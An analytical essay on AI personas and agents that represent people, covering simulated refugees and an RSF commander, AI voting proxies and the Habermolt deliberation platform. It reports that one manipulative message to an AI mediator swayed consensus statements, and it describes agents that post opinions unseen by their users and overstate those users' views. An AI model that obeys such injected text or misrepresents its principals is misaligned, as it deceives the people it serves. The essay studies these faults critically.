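The team had no survey of RSF commanders, so they judged Abdalla by reading a practice negotiation over aid convoys to the city of El Fasher. Abdalla insists on military escorts but accepts a monitoring body that includes local people and no soldiers, and later proposes joint inspection teams with neutral observers. Albrecht sees this as the tactical pragmatism typical of armed groups. It could equally be a chatbot's habitual courtesy, since four of the five replies open by expressing appreciation or understanding of something the negotiator has said. At the workshop, Matt Dawson, a US Army colonel at Columbia University, thought such personas could help to train young officers, but asked how accurate they would need to be first. An officer who had practised only with Abdalla might be badly unprepared for a real commander.

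The team then had the two personas discuss what would improve life in the region. Amina listed food, clean water, healthcare, schooling and safe spaces for women, and Abdalla endorsed the list. Amina replied that it was "encouraging to see someone in his position advocating for these changes", but that he must act on his words.

Albrecht sees surprising points of agreement in this conversation. Most of Metche's residents are Masalit, and Human Rights Watch, which the paper cites, has accused the RSF of ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity in the area they fled. Real survivors may or may not find a commander's support for women's safety encouraging. A language model wrote both sides of this conversation. A mediator who took it as a sign of common ground would be assuming that the Masalit are willing to believe their attackers, which none of them had said.

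### The case for simulated refugees

Albrecht's case rests largely on the faults of existing methods. Surveys and focus groups are slow and expensive, and during the 2014–2016 Ebola outbreak in West Africa they were also dangerous. Interpreters in humanitarian work are often untrained. Respondents may adjust their answers if they think the interviewer controls their rations, and the people allowed into a focus group may not be those who most need help. A persona can answer immediately, at little cost, and as often as needed. Simulated answers may be better than none when a survey is impossible, and they could also help staff draft questionnaires for real surveys or spot odd results.

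Much of this advantage disappears because the persona's answers come from earlier surveys and reports. If interpreters garbled those surveys, or refugees tailored their replies to please an agency, the persona repeats their errors. One workshop participant asked, "If these avatars reflect reports we wrote, are we just talking to ourselves?" Language also remains a barrier. Albrecht makes an exception for local languages with too little text to train a model on, and many Masalit speak one. In a sudden emergency, the available documents would describe life before it began.

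Metche is also a poor example of a place that surveyors can't reach. The team could score Amina only because aid organisations had already questioned refugees in Chad. If surveyors can't question people, nobody can check a persona against them, so the claim of "better than none" can't be tested. An agency with fluent answers from Amina may also be less cautious than one that knows it has no data.

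Grainne O'Hara, a former director of international protection at the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, asked the workshop why anyone would build a synthetic refugee when real ones can speak for themselves. Daniel Naujoks of Columbia University said, "Having one voice stand in for millions is not participation—it's misrepresentation." Salkin's exceptions for people who can't be present or can't safely come forward may cover some civilians inside Darfur, but generally not refugees whom aid workers see every day. Abdalla is easier to defend because a trainee can't rehearse with a real commander, and the rehearsal doesn't replace anyone at a meeting.

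Albrecht (2025) accepts much of this. *AI Agents in Global Governance* calls participation a right in itself, as well as a way to gather opinions, and says that AI proxies should add to it rather than replace it. By that standard, even a perfectly accurate Amina would not be an adequate substitute for refugees' own participation.

### What became of the experiment

Abdalla began as a project in Albrecht's class on AI for conflict prevention, according to People of Color in Tech's *The UN Has Created AI-Generated Refugees* (2025). Liselott Hitz, who led the research on the personas, told the workshop that the team had built them quickly, with very limited resources, as a demonstration, not a product. Her colleague Eleonore Fournier-Tombs worried that someone else would otherwise deploy similar personas without asking these questions.

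In a June follow-up, *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action*, Albrecht (2025) reported the workshop's objections at length and said the research was not proposing personas as ready solutions. When the press covered the story in July, he said he and his students had been "just playing around with the concept". In *A United Nations research institute created an AI refugee avatar*, Ha (2025) reported getting an error message when trying to register to talk to the avatars. The United Nations University's *Eduardo Albrecht* page now lists him as former personnel, with the working paper as his latest publication. There is no sign that any agency used Amina to allocate aid.

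The UN has returned to the idea in a more rigorous form. *Can AI help us hear communities more clearly and efficiently?* (MacLennan, Haupt and colleagues) describes SimulacraBench, a competition that UNHCR, UNICEF, the World Bank, the UN Behavioural Science Group and Stanford launched in August 2026. Entrants build systems to predict how tens of thousands of people in 15 countries answered surveys that the agencies have never released, so no system can have memorised the answers. Entrants submit their code and get back only a score, without seeing the data. The scoring also rewards systems for estimating their own uncertainty accurately, so answers given a 70% chance should be right about 70% of the time.

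This corrects the main faults of Amina's test but gives refugees no more say. One proposed use is to estimate the missing answers when people skip a question or drop out of a survey. A refugee who hangs up when asked whether she intends to go home may have good reasons for keeping quiet, and a successful model would answer for her. MacLennan and colleagues present this as a way to keep the results from reflecting only those who finish. It would do that, but it would also weaken one of the few ways she can refuse.

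### What co-governance would take in a camp

The working paper's most ambitious proposal is for affected communities to govern their personas jointly with the institutions that run them. Refugee-led organisations from Darfur would review Amina, with the right to approve, modify or even drive its development, and their decisions would influence the system for as long as it exists. The follow-up adds a right to reject. Agencies would pay for training so that these organisations could use that right, and would invest as much in governance as in the technology. The team describes no such review of Amina, which was open to the public when the paper appeared.

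The proposal leaves open who speaks for the residents. A Darfuri organisation with an office and an internet connection may be run by people who left years ago. Camp leaders live in Metche but may be mostly men, while Amina portrays a woman in a population of mostly women and children. A mostly female panel of residents drawn by lot would be more representative than either, but its members would need pay, training and protection from retaliation.

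The panel would also have to find out what Amina was saying. Its members couldn't approve every answer beforehand, because the model composes a new one for each user. They could approve the documents in the knowledge base, then check a random sample of answers each month. If 5% of all answers misrepresented the residents, a sample of 50 would include at least one of them about 92% of the time:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

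Written logs would be useless to many residents, since few women in the 2021 survey had been to school. Someone would have to read the answers aloud in Masalit or Arabic, so the project would again need the interpreters Amina was meant to replace. Albrecht also wants the system to explain, when asked, which documents it used and how it reasoned from them. That would help the panel trace a mistake to a particular report, but not to anything the model had learned in training.

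Workshop participants asked, "Who gets to approve Amina's voice? What if the community disagrees?" A single character is a poor way to represent a divided community. Suppose 60% of the panel want cash and 40% want food parcels, because the nearest market is unsafe for them. If Amina asks for cash, the minority's preference is lost. If Amina reports the 60–40 split, the answer is accurate, but an ordinary survey report would do as well. The agency could build several personas with different views, but users would need to know how many residents each one represented.

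The proposal hardly makes sense for Abdalla, because nobody would give the RSF a veto over how negotiators prepare to face it. Abdalla's accuracy matters most to the civilians whose food depends on the negotiations, and they don't belong to the community Abdalla portrays.

### Three preconditions

*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026), written for a workshop on policy simulation in April 2026, sets out more demanding terms. The paper is an argument rather than a study, and it doesn't discuss Amina, but Amina is a good case to try its terms on.

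Luo and colleagues' first precondition is that nobody should treat simulations of marginalised people as neutral technical outputs. Once a figure enters the official record, later studies may adopt it as a baseline, and the inequality behind it can then look like a technical finding. They argue that better data can't fully solve this, because past discrimination shaped the data too. *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* adds that every model it tested represented some groups less faithfully than others, with differences by race, nationality, language and economic status. Luo and colleagues would therefore not give such a simulation a significant role in policy unless its developers have calibrated it through a participatory process with the community, validated it against what members report of their own lives, and disclosed which differences among them it can't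 capture. Amina fails at least the first and third tests, because its developers don't describe involving refugees in calibrating it, and one character with one biography hides the differences between residents.

Luo and colleagues go too far on validation. They would count any divergence between a model's output and a community's reports as a failure of the model. That is a good rule for hopes, fears and priorities, but not for anaemia, because most people with anaemia don't know they have it and a blood test can detect it.

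The second precondition is that nobody should simulate a population without its participation. Luo and colleagues distinguish consultative participation, in which people comment on a simulation others have designed, from constitutive participation, in which they help choose which scenarios to run, whose behaviour to model and which outcomes to measure. The community should also receive the results in plain language and have a formal opportunity to contest their interpretation before anyone bases policy on them.

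Albrecht too says that participation should be more than consultative, but in his main example, refugee organisations review and approve Amina after the important choices have been made. Residents consulted earlier might have asked for a persona that explains their legal situation to donors, or for no persona at all. They might also have objected to some uses. Albrecht suggests questioning replicas of people about to be displaced, to predict where they will go. An aid agency could use the forecast to send food ahead, but so could an armed group that wanted to block the road. Luo and colleagues warn of such double use, citing officials who model immigrants to deport them more efficiently. In its report of a meeting on AI in humanitarian work, Wilton Park (2024) considers consent insufficient when hostile actors may obtain the data.

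The third precondition, accountability, has three parts. The official record must name who made each important choice, including who commissioned the simulation, picked the scenarios and validated it. The party that commissions a simulation must not control its validation. The people affected must have a formal way to contest both the simulation and its use. Otherwise the developer, client and policymaker can each blame the others, and a court has no traceable decision to examine.

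Amina does fairly well on the first part. The working paper names the researchers, students and software suppliers and prints every test question and answer, so an outsider can see that the 80% figure is weak, but it doesn't list the documents in the knowledge base. The test was not independent, because the project's own team chose the questions and marked the answers. Albrecht recommends clear channels for complaints when a system fails a community, but he describes none in the pilot. The legal remedies Luo and colleagues have in mind come from American discrimination law, which is of little use to a refugee in Chad, and UN bodies are generally immune from suit in national courts.

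To document all this, Luo and colleagues propose "simulation development and deployment reports". Developers would state who built a simulation, whom they consulted, how they validated it and why that was enough, and who should interpret the output. They would then add each later use, including failures. In Amina's case, the record of later uses would be the most valuable part. A resident of Metche can read in the working paper how the persona did in a test, but she would need a running record to learn whether an agency had consulted it before cutting the water budget.

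### Whether participation would work

The most obvious objection is that participation is slow, and no agency can spend three months forming a panel while cholera spreads. An agency could form the panel before any emergency and agree in advance on what the persona may be used for. But it could then telephone those few dozen residents directly, which would be nearly as quick as asking Amina and more reliable. A persona that residents govern properly is therefore most useful for tasks that shouldn't take up their time, such as training new staff or weeding out confusing questions.

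Participation can also be captured, because whoever controls the panel controls what donors hear from "refugees". In a camp short of food, people have reason to compete for that control. Drawing members by lot, replacing them often and publishing dissenting opinions would make capture harder. Outside oversight might help when residents can't protect themselves, but UNHCR, the obvious choice to act for them, is also a likely user of the persona.

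Finally, participation could become a formality. Albrecht observes that refugees tailor their answers to people who control essential supplies. They have the same reason to approve an avatar that an aid agency seems to want. In his follow-up, he warns of an "illusion of community engagement", and a panel that approves everything would make the illusion more convincing, since the agency could say that the refugees had agreed. Luo and colleagues' requirement of formal recourse is meant to prevent this, but it will work only if residents can switch the persona off without risking their rations. The agency could make that more credible by having an organisation that distributes no aid run the panel, and by holding a secret vote on whether to keep the persona.

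## Models trained to take a particular person's place in a group decision

Researchers at Google DeepMind have trained language models to stand in for individual members of a group, such as a committee or a citizens' assembly, when they are absent, whereas Amina was one character for a whole camp. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) defines what such a model would have to get right and tests two of them on debates between British volunteers.

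### The same outcome without the person

Jarrett and colleagues consider it both too strict and too lenient to judge an agent by whether it writes what the person would have written. It is too strict because a committee's decision seldom depends on a member's spelling or favourite phrases, so an agent can get those wrong without doing harm. It is too lenient because small errors can grow over several rounds of discussion. A slight change of emphasis in the first round may alter the draft that everybody answers in the second, and eventually the decision.

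They therefore compare outcomes. Let π* be the behaviour of the real participants, π̃ the behaviour of the same group after an agent has replaced one or more of them, τ the decision procedure and ω the outcome. Q(ω) is the value of that outcome to each participant. The agent is a perfect representative if

E[Q(ω) | π*, τ] = E[Q(ω) | π̃, τ]

for every procedure τ and every way of valuing outcomes Q under consideration. E means the average over many runs, since neither people nor models respond identically each time. Replacing a person with the agent should, in other words, leave the group with an outcome that its members value as highly, on average, as the one they would have reached themselves. An agent that falls short gets a score equal to the largest gap between the two sides, so zero is the best possible.

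### The test on British debates

The data came from an earlier study of an AI mediator. Groups of three to five people considered a contentious question, such as whether to adopt a universal basic income, and each person wrote an opinion. The mediator, a language model, combined the opinions into a draft statement meant to win as much approval as possible. Each participant then wrote a critique of the draft, and the mediator revised the statement. The participants never saw one another's contributions. The study included 2,290 people and 1,662 debates.

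The agents replaced participants only in writing the critique. Jarrett and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, one with a billion weights and one with 30 billion, to give a higher probability to the critiques participants had actually written. Each prompt contained the question, the participant's opinion on it, the draft, and what the participant had written in other debates. The researchers trained the models on writing from 1,828 people and tested them on 462 others, so an agent in the test had access to the writing of the person it represented only through the prompt.

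A person's past writing was much more useful than demographic facts, and adding the facts to the writing made hardly any difference. In a debate about a tax on the very wealthy, one participant supported the tax but feared that it would drive rich people abroad if it were too severe. The larger fine-tuned model produced the same objection, while the smaller one produced only general approval of the draft.

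The researchers next gave the mediator the agents' critiques in place of one participant's or the whole group's, and compared the revised statements with those based on the real critiques. Another model estimated how much each participant would agree with each statement. Estimated agreement fell considerably when the critiques came from models without fine-tuning, but little or not at all when they came from fine-tuned models.

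These results are promising, but language models did all the judging. No participant read what an agent had written on their behalf or rated the statement that resulted. Jarrett and colleagues accept that human endorsement is the most solid basis for calling an agent representative and recommend testing for it.

### A wrong vote that changes nothing

Even a perfect score wouldn't guarantee that an agent had represented the person correctly. Suppose five people vote on a proposal by simple majority. Four are in favour, but one of the four sends an agent, which votes against. The proposal still passes by three votes to two, as it would have passed if that person had voted.

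| | In favour | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes in person | 4 | 1 | Passes |
| One supporter's agent votes against | 3 | 2 | Passes |

The agent meets the condition because everyone gets the same outcome they would have had anyway. But it voted the opposite way from how its owner wanted, and the minutes will list her as an opponent.

Such errors stay hidden unless one vote decides the matter. If each of the other four people supports a typical proposal with a probability of 80%, independently of the rest, they will split two against two only 15% of the time:

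6 × 0.8² × 0.2² ≈ 0.15

An agent that always voted against its owner's wishes would therefore leave the outcome unchanged in about 85% of decisions. In a large electorate, it could vote this way for a lifetime without changing a result.

The formal definition offers some protection, because it takes the largest gap across a whole class of procedures. If the class included a rule requiring four votes out of five, this agent would fail, since the proposal would no longer pass. But the experiment used only one procedure, the AI mediator, under which a bad agent could also go largely undetected. PaLM 2, a larger Google model, compared the final statements with those based on real critiques. When the weakest agent replaced one participant, its score was only 13 percentage points below the highest possible, compared with 30 points when it replaced the whole group. Jarrett and colleagues attributed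 this to the mediator, which tended to disregard outlying critiques. Someone with an unusual objection, who may have the most reason to want it on record, could thus have a very bad agent without much effect on the score, because the mediator would probably have ignored her real objection too.

Jarrett and colleagues built the agents to try out decision procedures cheaply before real people use them. They write that they are "not advocating for their deployment as substitutes for human accountability in decision-making". *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025), however, cites their results in support of using such agents to express shareholders' preferences at scale.

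### Augmented democracy

César Hidalgo, who studies collective learning, proposed software representatives for citizens in a 2018 TED talk. In "augmented democracy", everyone could have a digital twin that predicts how they would vote on each bill before parliament. Hidalgo argues in *Augmented Democracy* that the main obstacle to direct democracy is people's limited attention rather than the technology to reach them. When Madrid let residents decide how to spend €30 million, only a few proposals received more than a few dozen votes. A twin could follow hundreds of decisions that its owner has no time for. It could also let her support the parts of a party's programme she likes without supporting the rest.

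As proposed, this plan would give citizens more power than most simulations do. They would supply their data voluntarily and could withdraw it at any time. They would choose the prediction algorithm from an open market and correct the twin when it predicted wrongly. Hidalgo wants trials to be unofficial and non-binding, so a mistaken prediction would have no consequences for the twin's owner. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* nevertheless counts augmented democracy among the ideas that give people no further say in how a twin represents them. That description is unfair to the proposal, though it does fit an early test that Hidalgo helped to run.

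For that test, *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) used data from a website that asked Brazilians to choose between two policy proposals at a time during the 2022 presidential election. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a doctoral thesis that reprints the study, reports that 267 anonymous volunteers on the site made 8,719 choices among 67 proposals, about 33 each out of 2,211 possible pairs.

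The researchers fine-tuned six language models on data from half of the volunteers and used them to predict the choices of the other half. For each person in the second half, a model received a short profile that included age, sex, education, location and political leaning, but none of that person's choices. The models were right about 70% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In most comparisons, they were also more accurate than a rule that assumed people always preferred the proposals of their own side's candidate.

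The models were more useful for estimating the group's preferences. The researchers scored each proposal by how often it won its comparisons, first using everyone's choices and then using those of a random 5% of volunteers, about 13 people. The small sample's scores accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in the full group's scores. Adding a model's predictions for some of the other volunteers raised this to about 75%.

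The models' predictions would help a city that could question only 13 people, but not a volunteer whose choices the model got wrong one time in four. Because the site was anonymous, nobody could have shown her the predictions. The models were less accurate for conservatives, centrists and people without a degree, and some models often changed their answers when the researchers reversed the order of the two proposals. Gudiño and colleagues concluded that language models weren't ready for a full system of augmented democracy.

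### Later tests

How accurately models vote in a person's place depends heavily on the kind of vote. In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) had models vote in place of real people in US presidential elections and in Aarau, Switzerland, where residents divided a public budget among many projects. The models' choices matched the human ones 84.5% of the time in the presidential elections. In Aarau's actual vote, the average match was under 6%, measured by comparing projects in pairs.

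The agents' ballots bore little resemblance to those of the people they stood for, but the winning projects matched far better, at about 70% under two counting rules that aim to represent voters proportionally. One of them, equal shares, gives each voter an equal part of the budget, which can be spent only on projects that voter supports. The result resembles that of the five-person vote, but on the scale of a town.

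Errors that lean the same way add up instead of cancelling out. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, gave two models the profiles of thousands of Americans who had reported their votes in 2012, 2016 or 2020. For 2020, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Llama model from Meta each predicted about 85% of individual votes correctly and came within about three points of the overall result. But both put Democratic support among Native American voters nearly 14 points too high, though the sample included only 89 of them. Claude also underestimated Democratic support among men by 8 to 11 points in all three elections.

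Asking repeatedly didn't help, because Claude gave the same answer five times out of five for more than 99% of voters. An instruction not to under-represent the preferences of a voter's racial community doubled Claude's 2020 error for Native Americans. Leaving information out of the profile sometimes worked better. Omitting the voter's gender cut Claude's largest error for either gender by 42%, with no significant loss of accuracy, but when race was left out, Claude underestimated Democratic support among Black voters by 18.5 points. If people controlled their own profiles, a Black voter who left out her race for privacy might get a less faithful agent and wouldn't know it without seeing test results like these.

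### Objections to software delegates

*One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) goes beyond unofficial trials and proposes that agents vote on all legislation. Each owner would decide how much freedom to give the agent and when to step in. Lavi compares this to hiring a lawyer, which is apt in one respect, since clients appoint their lawyers and can dismiss them.

The comparison between an agent and a lawyer fails when the ballot is secret. A client can check her lawyer's work because there is a record of it, but a secret ballot leaves no record linking a vote to a voter. If an owner can look up how her agent voted, her husband or employer can demand to see it too. Lavi replies that people care less about political anonymity than they used to, and might not need it once power is widely distributed. But Lavi underestimates the pressure a family or workplace can apply.

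*Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) argues that language models "should be kept well clear of formal democratic decision-making processes", because people with competing interests need fair and transparent procedures to reconcile them. It argues that the models are better used in the informal public sphere, where people look for information and hold leaders to account. Connor makes a related objection to Polis, a platform where people vote on one another's short comments, and to its experiments with language models. Connor argues that these produce "illusions of consensus" and detach public opinion from the people who supposedly hold it.

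Gudiño-Rosero shares some of these worries. Citizens who trust their twins may stop trying to understand what they are voting on, and an authoritarian government could use the twins' data for surveillance. Other participants could also manipulate the process. In simulated debates, a single message written to manipulate an AI mediator changed the stance of the consensus statement in 58% of cases, and defences reduced this only to 20%. Even a faithful agent is of little use to a person if someone else's message can override everyone's opinions. Gudiño-Rosero now suggests that citizens should control the models, code and data behind their twins. If that proves too hard to govern, developers could instead model elected representatives from their public records.

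### Simulating the public to settle questions for AI

A simulated group could also decide how AI systems themselves should behave. In March 2023 Jan Leike, then a leader of alignment research at OpenAI, published such a plan on his own behalf, titled *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values*. He observed that chatbots already face questions of value, such as whether to refuse to tell a racist joke or what to say about abortion. Later systems may help decide which research to pursue or which drugs are safe to approve. Leike suggested collecting the deliberations of small assemblies of randomly chosen citizens and training a model on them. The model could then simulate deliberations on new questions.

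Jarrett and colleagues cite the proposal when they mention simulated democracy as an area their work might affect, but other projects have consulted real people. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) points out that governments, firms and charities already use technology for public deliberation, and presents it as a way to align powerful systems with what people want. A transcript published by PDIS, a digital office of the Taiwanese government, describes an assembly that worked with OpenAI to weigh competing values such as honesty and harmlessness. It also mentions an online forum for which 1,000 American survey participants set the agenda.

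Citizens in the original assemblies could agree to the use of their words, but their consent wouldn't entitle a model to answer for the millions who weren't there. A legislature that convenes a real assembly sets the question and decides what to do with the answer. It could do the same for a simulation, and could authorize it only for certain subjects and a fixed period. An AI company that commissions a simulation for its own product has no comparable authority, least of all over users in countries that had no participants.

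Correction would be harder still, since nobody knows what the public would have decided. The operator could convene real assemblies on a random selection of the questions and promise beforehand to adopt their answers wherever they differed from the simulation's. But a simulation answers whatever question the operator typed, while members of a real assembly can reject the wording or ask to hear from another expert. By the time an assembly met, a chatbot might have given millions of users the wrong answer, so the operator would also need to tell them that the answer had changed.

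### Whether fidelity can replace consent

An agent that could correctly predict every one of a person's votes would still need her permission to cast them. A bank clerk may know that a customer always pays her rent on the first of the month, but that doesn't allow him to sign the cheque for her. Voting is something a person does as well as a source of information about what she wants, and she may stay at home in protest or change her mind in the polling station. A correct prediction of her choice doesn't show that she wanted anyone to make it for her. Someone also has to decide when the agent is accurate enough to act, and if nobody asks her, the operator will decide.

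The best argument for these agents concerns people who wouldn't take part anyway. Majumdar and colleagues used surveys to identify Aarau voters who resembled likely abstainers, then replaced their ballots with AI ones. The result was closer to that of the full vote than when those ballots were left out, and agents were more effective for likely abstainers than for voters picked at random. Someone who can't use the voting website might well prefer a faithful agent to having no vote. But the study also counted people who distrust institutions as likely abstainers. Some of them may abstain on purpose, and an agent supplied by the institution would override that choice.

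Using agents to vote for people who abstain can also make the result less accurate. Suppose 1,000 abstainers would have split evenly between two candidates, so their absence doesn't affect the margin. If their agents overstate one candidate's support by 14 points, roughly the error that Qi and colleagues found for Native American voters, the agents split 640 to 360 and give that candidate a false lead of 280 votes. If the abstainers had instead favoured the candidate by 800 to 200, their absence would have removed 600 votes from the margin, and the agents' error of 280 would be the smaller harm. In general, agents bring the margin closer to the truth only if their error is smaller than the group's distance from an even split. Claude's errors for American men are probably larger than that distance, because men as a whole usually divide more evenly than 60 to 40.

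The reply does justify giving absent people's predicted views some weight. A council could publish what the agents of absent residents would have chosen, label it as a prediction and invite those residents to correct it. It should ask the residents' permission before counting the agents' choices as votes. This is usually possible, since most abstainers have an address, and answering one letter about appointing an agent takes less time than following a year of votes. Habermolt's users already appoint their own agents and can correct what those agents submit. The case for acting without permission is strongest for people who cannot be reached or can no longer answer.

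## Habermolt: AI representatives whose users can inspect and correct them

Joseph Low and Oscar Duys built Habermolt during a research fellowship in 2026 and opened it to the public. Low and colleagues offer it as an answer to their own complaint about unaccountable simulations, so it is a good place to find out whether people who can inspect and correct their AI representatives actually do so.

### From interview to opinion

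A new user begins by chatting with her agent, a language model instructed to be casual, keep its messages short and ask one question at a time. When she reveals something about her values, the agent saves a note in its memory, a text document that she can read and edit. The agent decides what to ask and what to save, which gives it a good deal of influence. In a retrospective that the Cooperative AI Foundation published in July 2026, Low and Duys describe a deliberation on banning social media for under-15s. A parent leans towards a ban if the agent asks how worried she is about children's mental health online, but against one if it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

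The user also sets a "heartbeat", a schedule on which the agent looks through the open deliberations. It joins those for which it judges that it has enough information about her, and writes an opinion of two to four sentences for each without consulting her. She may never have heard of most of these deliberations. If she sends the agent to a particular deliberation herself, it first interviews her about the topic. Users can also connect an outside agent that runs on OpenClaw, a program for personal AI agents.

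Habermolt instructs its agents to state the user's position in the first sentence, to avoid phrases such as "on the other hand", and not to present both sides. If the memory gives no clear signal on a topic, the agent should say that it has no clear position. These rules are meant to keep the agents from all producing the same balanced summary, but they can make a user with real reservations sound surer than she is.

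### How one statement wins

Agents can read all the opinions in a deliberation. If an agent judges that an important position is missing, it may write a candidate statement for the whole group to adopt. Every agent then ranks all the candidates, and Habermolt picks the group's consensus statement using the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares candidates in pairs.

If a majority prefers one statement to each of the others, that statement wins. But majorities can also go round in a circle, as in this invented vote by nine agents on social media for under-15s:

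| Agents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Ban it | Let parents decide | Require safer apps |
| 3 | Let parents decide | Require safer apps | Ban it |
| 2 | Require safer apps | Ban it | Let parents decide |

The ban beats parental choice by six to three, parental choice beats safer apps by seven to two, and safer apps beat the ban by five to four. To break the circle, the Schulze method also counts indirect wins. Parental choice beats the ban indirectly, because it beats safer apps and safer apps beat the ban. An indirect win is only as strong as its weakest step:

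parental choice over the ban = min(7, 5) = 5

The ban's direct win over parental choice has a strength of 6, so the ban finishes ahead. It also finishes ahead of safer apps, because its indirect win over safer apps has a strength of min(6, 7) = 6, while safer apps' direct win over the ban has a strength of only 5. The ban therefore becomes the consensus statement.

Suppose one of the four users in the top row discovers that her agent has misunderstood her. She would rather let parents decide, and a ban is her last choice. After she edits the ranking, three agents have the top row's order and four have the second row's. The ban's win over parental choice shrinks to five against four, while parental choice's indirect win grows to min(7, 6) = 6, so parental choice becomes the consensus statement. Habermolt recalculates the result after every edit, and a deliberation stays open until its creator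 closes it, so one person's correction can change the outcome weeks later.

The recalculation needs complete rankings, so when an agent adds a new statement, Habermolt inserts it in the middle of every existing ranking, where it stays until an agent moves it at a later heartbeat. The middle is a neutral position, but the platform temporarily ranks the statement on behalf of a user when neither she nor her agent has read it.

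### Opinions that resemble one another

When Low and colleagues analysed the platform, it held 140 deliberations, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions, or about 15 opinions per agent. To see whether agents expressed their users' particular views, they measured how much the opinions within each deliberation resembled one another. Software turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors a and b:

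similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The score is 1 if the vectors point in exactly the same direction, and lower the more they diverge.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Mean similarity | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, by a Habermolt agent | 0.745 | 766 |
| By an outside agent | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

Agents working from memory wrote opinions that were more alike than those written after a topic interview. In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 memory-based opinions in one deliberation opened with the words "Technical safety governance is". Nearly all the agents in that deliberation had what Low and colleagues call a substantial memory, though the threshold was only 200 characters, or about two sentences. The outside agents presumably ran on a wider range of models, but their opinions were just as similar. Language models in general seem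 to give a standard answer when they have little information about the user.

Agents with more notes in memory wrote opinions that were very slightly more similar to the others, with a rank correlation of 0.15. Low and colleagues point out that users with long profiles may be more alike. Another likely reason is that most of the notes are unrelated to the question. The Columbia researchers similarly found that 500 earlier answers did little to help their twins answer an unrelated new question.

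This is weak evidence of misrepresentation, because people who agree with one another should have similar opinions. Only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and the users who gave those interviews probably cared more about the subject and had more to say. Low and colleagues argue that differences between users cannot explain the whole gap, but such differences could explain much of it. Showing users the opinions and asking whether they were right would have been a more direct test. The users had also chosen to try an experimental platform for AI agents, so they are hardly typical of the public.

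Low and colleagues used AI judges to compare the consensus statements from Habermolt's procedure and nine others on ten deliberations. A model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic compared each statement with one that a single model had written from all the opinions, and judged which of the two each agent would recognise as representing its user. Habermolt's statements won 62% of the comparisons according to OpenAI's model and 93% according to Anthropic's, the best result of the ten with both judges. But for another procedure, in which a single model was told to be specific, the statements won 26% of the comparisons according to one judge and 87% according to the other. Because the judges can disagree this much, their verdicts can't replace the users' own.

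The judges did agree that Habermolt's winning statements were vague. The statements averaged 2.2 and 1.5 on a five-point scale of how readily an official could act on them. A statement at level 2 names a kind of action but not who should take it. Low and Duys compare the process to a popularity contest that favours bland statements. Few users would object to such a statement, even though it would give most of them nothing they wanted.

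### Eight users out of 91

Only eight of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through one of Habermolt's own agents had ever revised one. Low and colleagues also report that 82% of opinions never changed. Eight people can hardly have revised all of the other 18%, so the agents, which can update opinions at a heartbeat, probably made most of those changes.

The 83 users who revised nothing may have been satisfied. The right to dispute a card payment is useful even though few bank customers use it in any given month. But bank customers receive a statement that lists every payment, and Habermolt sends its users nothing so complete, so their silence is much weaker evidence of agreement than a bank customer's. The agents' opinions also resembled one another so closely that it would be surprising if they had nearly always been right about their users.

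Low and Duys favour inattention as the explanation. In their experience, people don't check an agent when the outcome of the deliberation won't change anything. If they are right, users would check more carefully when, say, a tenants' committee relied on the result to approve a rent increase. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it on the platform.

Other users may not have known that there was anything to check. The platform saves users time through the heartbeat, which lets an agent contribute to deliberations its user has never heard of. If she doesn't know that her agent has contributed, she has had no chance to object, unlike a user who ignores a notice.

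Low and colleagues examined 15 criticisms that users wrote in 12 exchanges with their agents, each about a particular contribution. Users saved a new version in nine of the exchanges, though in two of those they had to add whole sentences by hand. In the other three, they gave up. One of those three users had objected that central planning failed in the Soviet Union, and the agent's rewrite conceded the point but still concluded in favour of world government.

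Users most often complained that a claim was too strong, that the agent had left out a second position they also held, or that the text was hard to read. One user changed a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Habermolt's ban on hedging probably caused some of the overstatement. Another user, who couldn't follow the expert prose in her agent's contribution, wrote, "I don't even know what this is saying." She could see the contribution but couldn't judge whether she agreed with it, so the platform also has to keep the text simple enough for users to check.

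Habermolt could find out which explanation is right by showing randomly chosen users a random sample of their own agent's opinions and asking whether the opinions are accurate. If most users approved, satisfaction would explain most of the silence. If many found errors, the platform could ask them whether they had known about the deliberation. Users who didn't know need better notices, while users who knew and didn't care need a reason to look.

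### One email for twenty contributions

Habermolt tries to bring users back with a weekly email. A language model compares each of the agent's unreviewed actions with the user's stored memory and estimates the risk that the action misrepresents her. The email headlines the riskiest action and links to a page where she can edit the text, withdraw it or ask the agent to rewrite it.

A busy agent might make 20 contributions a week, two of which misrepresent its user. Over a year, it would make 1,040 contributions, 104 of them wrong, and the user would receive 52 emails.

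| How well the email works | Wrong contributions she sees in a year | Wrong contributions she never sees |
|---|---|---|
| It always features a wrong one, and she reads every email | 52 | 52 |
| It always features a wrong one, and she reads one email in four | 13 | 91 |
| It features one at random, and she reads every email | About 5 | About 99 |

Even with a perfect selection, a perfectly diligent user would miss half the errors. The average Habermolt agent has been much less active than this, with about 15 opinions in all, but the platform is meant to let people take part in far more decisions than they could follow themselves.

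The selection also misses errors in the agent's memory, because the model checks each action against that memory. Suppose the memory records that Maria opposes all road charges, when she opposes only the one planned for her own street. The model will rate an opinion that repeats this mistake as safe because it matches the memory. Users would catch more of these errors if the email also included one contribution chosen at random.

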